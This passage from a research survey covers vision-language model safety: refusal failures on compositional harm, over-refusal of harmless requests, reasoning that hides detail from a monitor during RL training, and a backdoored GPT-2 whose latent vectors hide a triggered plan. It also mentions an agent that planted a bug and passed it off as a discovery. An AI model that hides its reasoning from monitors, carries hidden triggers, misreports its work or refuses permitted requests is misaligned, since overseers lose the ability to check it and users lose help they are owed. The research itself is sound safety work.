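BBQ-V contains requests to pick out people in a scene when the only basis for choosing is a stereotype. The model reasoned that it should refuse about two-thirds of these requests, but it still marked someone in more than 99% of cases. Two safety instructions raised that two-thirds share to 67.0% and 68.1% and left refusals below 1%. One of the instructions let the model decline by returning dummy coordinates, so the lack of a way to refuse within the format doesn't explain the result.

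The model could evidently refuse the same requests when it had to answer in words. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that developers teach refusal with written answers and marking with coordinates, and that the refusal training doesn't carry over to marking. Their measurements fit this explanation. On a scale where 0 is the average activation for harmless text prompts and 1 the average for harmful ones, the harmful box requests averaged only 0.08. But they took that measurement at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the objection the model wrote afterwards affected its activations.

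In their audit of vision-language models, Lee and colleagues call a response informed compliance when it shows awareness of a hazard but still gives the help requested. They judge recognition and refusal separately, because a single "safe" or "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish between them. VisionReasoner's results on BBQ-V look like informed compliance, but the objection in its reasoning may often have been that the picture gave no evidence for choosing anyone, which isn't the same as recognising harm.

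In the other two tests, the reasoning seldom contained an objection, so making the answer follow the reasoning would have prevented few of the harmful replies. The large gap on BBQ-V shows that a written objection can fail to affect the answer, but this result comes from one model, one kind of harm and one kind of output.

### Reasoning that stops describing the picture

A chain of thought can also be consistent with the answer and still reveal little about how the model reached it. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) followed Qwen3-VL-8B through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding safe replies to questions about pictures. The average reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852, while the model's reasoning became harder for a monitor to judge.

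The monitor was GPT-4o, which read the question, the reasoning and the answer but didn't see the picture. It had to predict whether each example met two conditions: a high safety reward, and a second model's judgement that the reasoning was free of evasion and that someone could check it against a safety policy. The researchers multiplied the monitor's accuracy on examples that met both conditions by its accuracy on the others:

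$$\text{monitorability} = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

Random guessing would score 0.25. The score was 0.648 before training, reached 0.685 around step 80 and then fell to 0.394. If both accuracies were equal, each would have fallen from about 80% at the start to 63% at the end.

Mao and colleagues trace the fall to stock phrases that replaced details of the picture. They sorted the words of the reasoning into descriptions of the picture, facts about the subject, and stock phrases, such as an instruction to identify what the question is about. Stock phrases grew from roughly 28% to 49% of the sorted text. Just before answering, the model also paid disproportionate attention to them in layers 8 to 18. In the glacier example, the assistant might write that the request needs care and that a responsible answer should respect the rules, without mentioning the ice or Argentina, so a reader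 couldn't tell whether it had recognised anything in the photographs.

To test for a cause, the researchers looked for components of the model's activations linked to the stock phrases, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. Suppressing 20 of these components per layer raised monitorability by 0.093 more than suppressing randomly chosen ones. That is about a third of the drop in monitorability since the start of training, so these components account for only part of the drop.

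The researchers call the change obfuscation but don't claim that the model intends to hide anything. Their definition also covers a chain of thought that has merely become shorter, if it leaves out evidence a monitor needs. The labels come mostly from other models, although people agreed with them on 84% of the examples they checked, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about training only for safer answers, because the reasoning behind them can become less informative.

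### How continuous latent tokens work

Some vision-language models replace part of their written reasoning with continuous latent tokens, which are vectors the model feeds back to itself instead of words. The four models that Viveiros and colleagues studied may write some text first, then output a marker that opens a latent block. After a fixed number of vectors, a closing marker ends the block and the model continues in words. It can then attend to the latent vectors as well as the picture and the earlier text.

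During training, developers give the model a helper image for each question, such as a close-up of the part that matters. In two of the four models, a vision encoder turns this image directly into a short series of target vectors $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_K$. The model learns to produce vectors $\hat z_k$ close to the targets while also learning to predict the right text $y$ from the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

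The first term measures errors in the text, and the second measures the distance $\ell$ from the targets. $\gamma$ sets the balance between them, and $z$ stands for the vectors the model reads while it learns the text. Three of the four models read the targets at this stage, and the fourth reads its own vectors. Developers usually drop the second term later and reward only the final result.

In principle, a latent vector could give the model another chance to refuse, as a written word does, because both feed a conclusion from a late layer back into the first layer. Latent vectors might work less well in practice. When a model writes "Argentina", it converts its internal result into a token it has read many times in training. A latent vector skips that conversion, and refusal training that relied mostly on words may not have taught the model to respond to it. This is a conjecture, because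 the experiments on these models measure accuracy and not refusal.

### Whether models use their latent tokens

Viveiros and colleagues replaced the latent vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or removed them altogether. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Supplying the ideal vectors, made from the helper image, barely improved accuracy. The models mostly answered from the picture and made little use of the latent tokens.

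The training data may explain this. Most helper images are crops of the original picture, so they add nothing that the model can't already see. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained one of the models, LanteRn, in two situations where the vectors carried extra information. In one, they hid the relevant part of the original picture, so only the helper image showed it. In the other, the model had to rotate a Tetris-like shape and choose the result from four options, with a helper image that showed the rotation.

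| Vectors supplied at test time | Ordinary pictures | Relevant part hidden | Rotation puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from the right helper image | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Made from an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |

The last two columns show that a model can depend on latent tokens when they contain information it needs, but the researchers supplied those tokens. When the model had to produce its own in the rotation puzzle, it scored 33%, about the same as a model trained with meaningless placeholders. The tokens the models produced for different questions were nearly identical and seldom resembled the right targets.

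Zhang, Tao and colleagues (May 2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, give a more favourable account of what the vectors contain. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use latent tokens and saved copies during training. When they gave the original model vectors from successively later copies, its accuracy rose steadily, so the vectors were becoming more useful. But the trained model's own accuracy fluctuated, and was no better after 2,500 training steps than after 500. Its attention had moved from the latent vectors to the picture, and the vectors increasingly just predicted the marker that closes the latent block.

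Zhang, Tao and colleagues propose that the model never learns to rely on the latent vectors because the two goals of training compete. The model can reduce its errors in the text fastest by using the picture directly. The researchers therefore leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the vectors separately for each question, in two stages. The first pulls the vectors towards the parts of the picture that receive the most attention from the question. The second favours vectors that make the model's predictions more confident from one latent step to the next.

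They report better results across eight benchmarks and four models. But greater confidence doesn't show that the vectors contain correct reasoning, and the first stage may help simply by presenting the relevant parts of the picture again. Both papers conclude that ordinary training leads models to underuse the vectors, but they differ on how informative the vectors are to begin with, possibly because they studied different training methods.

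*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) is closer to Viveiros and colleagues on this point. It tested whether further questions about the same picture could be answered from the latent vectors of a model called Monet, and found that the vectors contained too little visual information for accurate answers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) adds that the markers and format around a latent block, as well as the vectors inside it, can influence a model. Higher accuracy after training with latent tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons in them.

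### Safety tests of latent reasoning

In the most direct safety test of latent reasoning, *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) trained GPT-2, a very small text-only model with 124 million parameters, on everyday moral dilemmas. One trigger token in the prompt was meant to start immoral latent reasoning but leave the answer acceptable. A second trigger allowed an immoral answer, but only if the first was also present. The training worked as intended, with moral answers more than 91% of the time when one trigger or neither was present and 12.4% of the time when both were.

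Ramjee then trained a probe on prompts with the second trigger to detect whether the first was also present. On new prompts without the second trigger, where the answers looked alike with or without the first, the probe detected the first trigger with 89.4% accuracy from the first latent vector. Accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% by the sixth vector, where chance is 50%. Ramjee concludes that the model plans a bad action early and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the early vectors.

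The experiment can't establish that the probe detected immoral reasoning, because every supposedly immoral example contained the first trigger and no other example did. The probe may have detected only a fading trace of that token. A third trigger with no effect on behaviour would have been a useful control. The result does show that a latent vector can carry information about a condition that the answer doesn't reveal, in a model trained to conceal it.

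No published study appears to have measured refusal of compositional harm in a vision-language model that reasons in latent tokens. Researchers could test this with the method of Viveiros and colleagues, replacing the latent vectors while the model handles harmful combinations and their harmless counterparts. If refusals stayed the same, the inference that mattered for safety must have happened outside those vectors.

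### What people can still monitor

Written reasoning can be useful for oversight even when the model's answer doesn't follow from it. A monitor that read the objections in VisionReasoner's reasoning could have stopped about two-thirds of its answers on BBQ-V, but at most about one in eight on VLSU. It would also need to avoid false alarms on harmless requests. Reading the chain of thought works best as an additional check, because the absence of a written objection is poor evidence that the model detected no problem.

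Moving the reasoning out of words removes that check, but the activations can still be examined. In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks studied a related case in two large text models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, although a reader could learn nothing about the calculation from the dots.

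The researchers applied the logit lens at the filler tokens and gave the most prominent words and numbers to another model to interpret. This recovered the hidden intermediate results 82% to 94% of the time. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts correctly, both facts were often readable but their sum was not, so the readings could show which step had failed. When the researchers transplanted filler-token activations from one question into another, the model's answer moved towards the first question's answer, which is evidence that the model used those activations.

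Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are easy to name, such as a number or a city. A harmful meaning spread over several pictures may be much harder to recognise in a list of words, and trained latent vectors may not be as readable as activations at ordinary tokens. *RealGuard* (2026), a safety classifier that reasons in latent tokens, uses a separate small model to explain its verdicts on request. These explanations are easy to read but could be plausible and still inaccurate. Checking them would require changing the latent vectors and seeing whether the verdict and the explanation change together.

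## How training and steering can make refusal follow the inference

If a model never connects the two photographs with the rule about Argentina, a developer can train it on examples that spell out such connections. If the model makes the connection but answers anyway, more practice at reasoning may not help, and the developer has to make the connection more likely to lead to refusal. Most published methods aim for one of these two changes, but their tests seldom show which one occurred.

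### Teaching a model to relate two pictures

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), with about 4,000 training items and 2,300 test items. Each item pairs a request with two pictures that together make the request harmful. One privacy item, for example, uses two everyday pictures to imply covert surveillance. A large vision-language model wrote the training answers, which describe both pictures, explain the risk and then give a safe reply. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary questions to the training data and fine-tuned four smaller models, a procedure they call MIRage.

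After training, InternVL2.5-8B's harmful-response rate fell from 84.5% to 0.2% on test items where neither picture shows anything harmful. Nearly all of its replies named what the pictures showed and warned about the risk. The researchers trained the model on items whose wording still revealed a dangerous intent and tested it on neutrally worded ones, so it generalized to some extent from explicit wording to implicit harm.

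But the same procedure generated both sets, and every MIS test item is harmful. The model could have learned that requests in this style call for a warning, whatever the pictures show. Its accuracy on MuirBench, a multiple-choice test about several pictures, rose from 51.4% to 54.2%, so it doesn't reject pairs of pictures in general, but those questions look nothing like MIS requests.

MSSBench is a better test of whether the model uses the picture. It pairs the same harmless question with a picture that makes the situation safe or one that makes it dangerous. The model should help in the safe situation and warn in the dangerous one. These are the results for InternVL2.5-8B after different kinds of safety training:

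| Training | Correct when dangerous | Correct when safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 99.7% | 51.3% |
| Text only | 1.0% | 99.3% | 50.2% |
| One picture, short refusals | 60.3% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| One picture, explanations | 35.4% | 88.3% | 61.9% |
| Two pictures, explanations (MIRage) | 40.0% | 87.7% | 63.8% |

A model that warned at random would average 50%. By that average, the three methods that train on pictures are about equally good at telling dangerous situations from safe ones, and they differ mainly in how cautious they make the model. The model trained on short refusals caught the largest number of dangerous situations, but it also declined 49% of the safe requests paired with a blank white image, apparently because it had learned to treat any picture as a sign of danger.

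MIRage makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 such requests that tend to trigger refusals, its over-refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 20.3%. Ding and colleagues also removed privacy and self-harm from the training data and report that the model still handled both topics well, including on benchmarks with one image per request.

### Annotated reasoning and written rules

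Training a model on written explanations shows it what good reasoning looks like, but not where its own reasoning goes wrong. In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to show the model those errors too. Their SSUI dataset has 4,779 pairs of pictures and texts that are harmless separately but unsafe together, such as a question about household products that are dangerous to combine. Each pair comes with a step-by-step explanation of the danger.

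Their training method, Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), follows such an explanation and has the model write alternative continuations at each step $v_i$. It keeps one path that reaches the right answer, $\tau_i^+$, and one that doesn't, $\tau_i^-$. The model then learns to reproduce the reference explanation and to prefer the good path:

$$\mathcal{J} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(v_i \mid v_{i-1}) \;-\; \lambda k \sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(\tau_i^+) - \log p_\theta(\tau_i^-)\big)$$

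Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\lambda$ and $k$ set the weight of the comparison. In the glacier example, one continuation might note that both landmarks are in Argentina and check the rule, while the other goes straight to the capital. The two paths are identical up to that step, so the comparison trains the model on what it does next.

SRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VLSBench, where a picture makes a harmless text unsafe, from 20% to 67%. Its average on MSSBench rose from 55% to 74%, which the model couldn't have achieved by refusing everything. Cai and colleagues don't report the safe half separately, so some over-refusal is still possible. SRPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that compare only whole answers, all using SSUI data. The researchers report gains of more than 20 points in the safety and usefulness of the model's written reasoning, but they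 measured these on their own benchmark, which they had also used to choose $\lambda$.

In the glacier example, the model also has to connect what it infers from the photographs to the operator's rule. *MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a policy for each of 20 kinds of risk, and its training examples apply these policies in three steps. The model identifies what matters in the picture, cites the rule that covers the request and justifies its decision. An answer in this format would say that the photographs show Argentine landmarks, that the operator forbids discussing Argentina and that the assistant must therefore decline.

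Three small models trained this way gave safe replies to 95% to 97% of requests on MM-SafetyBench, which supplied none of the training data. The same models scored 59% to 72% after training on two older safety datasets. Their total scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with pictures, were 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than before training. Xia and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

### Rewarding the connection between picture and text

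Training a model to imitate explanations can also make it worse at labeling. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to label the items in MuPHI, their benchmark of pictures and captions that can be harmful together. When they trained it to write explanations as well, its macro-F1 was 78.4, compared with 90.0 for a model trained on the labels alone. The explanations were fluent, but some connected the picture and the caption incorrectly.

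Their alternative, Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning (CHIL), rewards the properties of a good explanation instead of its wording. After some training on labels, the model writes several answers to each item, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer describes the evidence, draws an inference and gives a verdict. Its score is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + 0.4\,c\,R_{\text{res}}$$

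$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{res}}$ is a small language model's grade for the explanation, from 0 to 1. The grader checks whether the inference connects a specific part of the picture with specific words, whether each step is supported by evidence already stated, and whether the verdict follows. The factor $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. Correct verdicts therefore score at least 1 and wrong ones at most −0.9, however good the explanation. The grader isn't given the picture, so it can judge only the structure of the explanation.

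Saha and colleagues trained three models on each of four meme datasets and tested them on the other three. CHIL beat training on labels alone in 29 of these 36 transfer tests. The reported average gain of 2.5 macro-F1 points excludes the nine tests of models trained on Facebook Hateful Memes. CHIL did worse in seven of those nine, possibly because that dataset's labels are inconsistent.

The improved transfer seems to come mostly from practice with right and wrong verdicts rather than from learning to connect pictures with text. In an ablation in the same paper, models rewarded only for the verdict transferred about as well. Adding the grader changed their average transfer scores by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points, within the normal variation between training runs. The grader did improve the explanations, raising scores for identifying the cause of harm by 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3.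 In the same ablation, InternVL3 transferred 3.7 points worse with CHIL than after training on labels, which is hard to reconcile with the gains reported in the main results.

CHIL also made Qwen2.5-VL only slightly more sensitive to changes in the caption. The model labelled both versions correctly in 25.1% of MuPHI pairs, up from 21.3%. This test didn't measure refusal, because the models only had to label the memes.

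### Carrying recognition into the refusal layers

Xiao and colleagues propose a steering method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts from the difference they had already measured between text requests that the model refuses and risky picture requests that it answers. This difference gives a candidate vector for every layer $\ell$ and token position $p$.

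The candidate that raises refusal most would be a poor choice, because it may do the same to harmless requests. Xiao and colleagues instead add each candidate to both kinds of request and choose the one with the largest difference in effect:

$$G_{\ell,p} = \Delta^{\ell,p}_{\text{risky}} - \Delta^{\ell,p}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average rise in the log-odds of a refusal. Suppose one candidate raises the log-odds by 6 for risky requests and 5 for harmless ones, while another raises them by 4 and 1. The second ranks higher despite its weaker effect on risky requests, because the difference between its two rises is 3, compared with 1 for the first.

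The researchers then adjust the chosen vector $v_0$ by training, which takes about 30 minutes on four GPUs. To track its effect, they measure how much a vector $v$ changes the activations $h$ at a later refusal layer, relative to their original size:

$$E(x; v) = \frac{\lVert h(x; v) - h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

A weighted sum of four losses guides the training:

- For risky requests, one loss penalises any fall in $E$ below its value with $v_0$.
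- For risky requests, another penalises any fall in the refusal score below its value with $v_0$.
- For harmless requests, one loss penalises any change in the refusal-layer activations.
- For harmless requests, another penalises any change in the model's predictions for the next token.

In use, SRT adds the finished vector to every token of every request. It has no separate step that detects risk, so it can be selective only if later layers respond differently to risky and harmless inputs. The table shows harmful-response rates with and without SRT.

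| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | With SRT | Gemma-3-12B | With SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench (unsafe picture, harmless text) | 34.1% | 1.5% | 69.4% | 3.0% |
| HoliSafe (unsafe picture, harmless text) | 92.5% | 64.5% | 96.7% | 64.6% |
| SIUO (each harmless alone) | 46.7% | 19.8% | 68.9% | 23.4% |
| HoliSafe (each harmless alone) | 56.7% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 21.6% |

The VLSBench rates make the method look better than it is because 300 of the training items came from that benchmark. But with training on SIUO instead, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate on VLSBench was still only 3.2%, so the method doesn't depend on training with the same kind of item. The high remaining rates for unsafe pictures in HoliSafe may partly reflect its scoring, which checks for refusal phrases and can count a suitable warning as unsafe.

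SRT had little effect on ordinary questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on three general tests changed by about one point or less, though one of those tests, MM-Vet, had supplied the harmless training examples. On SIUO, the share of its replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so it didn't simply refuse more. In Gemma-3-12B, training the vector made the model more useful but less safe than it was with the original vector, raising its MM-Vet score from 56.0 to 62.3 and its harmful-response rate on SIUO from 11.4% to 23.4%.

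None of these tests measures how the steered models handle harmless requests that resemble risky ones. One of the paper's examples suggests this could be a problem. A user asks how to invite a musical friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the photograph shows that the friend has one hand. The steered model notices this but says it can't help, when it could have suggested a duet that suits the friend.

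The researchers found that steering moved the models' activations along the refusal direction, as expected from a vector they had chosen and trained to raise refusal. Image tokens with a harmful meaning also received more attention, although no training loss targeted this. The vector may therefore help the model take the picture into account, but nobody has tested whether the refusals depend on that extra attention. SRT adds the same vector whether the photographs show Argentina or Chile, so the model still has to work out which country they show.

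### Steering refusal by topic

*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of an operator banning a topic, because it lets a developer choose which subjects a model may answer questions about. Written instructions alone hardly worked. When the prompt allowed only biology questions, the four models refused at most 3% of questions on other subjects.

To get a stronger signal, the researchers add a short refusal to the end of each forbidden question and measure how this changes the activations. A small network then learns to make the same change without the added refusal. A gate, trained to stay closed for allowed questions, limits over-refusal. In one comparison, the steered model refused 97.0% of allowed questions without the gate and 0.5% with it. It refused 95.0% of forbidden questions either way.

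A further loss compares the change with one computed from images alone, so that the decision depends on what the picture shows. But the tests sort ordinary exam questions by subject, and the text of a question often reveals its subject, so the tests don't show whether the method would work when the model has to infer the forbidden topic from two photographs.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

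*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to train a model's silent reasoning without training its answers. The idea is that a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, so training what it would say if interrupted could change how it reasons uninterrupted.

The Anthropic researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one. They then added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. To produce an answer for training, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on its answer to the question. The training data for this method, called counterfactual reflection training, never includes examples of how to continue the task.

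The trained model ran without interruption in two tests. In one, it had to summarise the work of an agent that had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. In the other, a role-play prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Lower scores mean more honest replies.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, concepts removed | Trained, concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
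| Summary of fabricated work | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens, the researchers' method for reading unspoken concepts. To find out whether these concepts mattered, the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. This eliminated most of the improvement in the first test. In the second, it made both models less honest, but the trained model kept about three-quarters of its advantage, so the implanted concepts explain a much smaller part of the gain there.

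To apply this to the glacier example, trainers would stop the model after the question and ask it whether any rule applies. They would train it to answer that both photographs show Argentina and that the operator has forbidden the topic, or, if the photographs were from Chile, that the rule doesn't apply. If the approach carried over, the model would then make this comparison silently before answering, without being interrupted. Nobody appears to have tried this with pictures or refusals. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal, even though much of the gain in the role-play test came from replies that refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it.

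### Why a better score doesn't identify the repair

Suppose a model infers the harmful meaning of a request with probability $j$ and, when it does, refuses with probability $r$. If it misses the meaning, it may still refuse out of general caution, with probability $b$. Its refusal rate on harmful requests is then

$$P(\text{refusal}) = jr + (1-j)b$$

If $j$ and $r$ are both 0.6 and $b$ is 0, the model refuses 36% of harmful requests. Training could raise this to 60% by making the model infer every harmful meaning, refuse whenever it infers one, or refuse 60% of the requests whose harmful meaning it misses. The benchmark score alone wouldn't show which change had occurred. Testing the model on harmless counterparts would reveal the added caution in the third case, but it wouldn't distinguish better inference from a stronger link between inference and refusal.

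The tests of these methods leave other gaps as well:

| Method | Evidence on over-refusal | Test on new harms or datasets | Several pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRage (MIS) | Rose on two benchmarks | Two categories left out of training | Yes, two per request |
| SRPO (SSUI) | Only within the MSSBench average | Other benchmarks | No |
| MSR-Align | None | Other benchmarks | No |
| CHIL | False alarms in labels, not refusals | Other meme datasets | No |
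| SRT | Ordinary questions only | Other benchmarks | No |
| Steering by topic | 0.5% of allowed questions refused | None, as it used school subjects | Not separately |
| Counterfactual reflection | None | Honesty tests unlike the training tasks | No pictures |

Only MIRage was tested on harm spread across several images, and its evaluation was based on the model's replies. Replies can't show whether the model used its written explanation when it gave a warning, or wrote the explanation but warned out of learned habit.

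Researchers could test which step training improves by measuring the same model before and after training. If MIRage helps the model join the rule to the photographs, a signal that the two match should appear where there was none before. If a method improves only the link to refusal, that signal should stay the same but start to move the activations along the refusal direction. Researchers could then replace the trained model's internal representation of Argentina with that of Chile, leaving the photographs and the rule unchanged. A model whose refusal follows the inference should then answer "Santiago", while one that has only become more cautious should still refuse.
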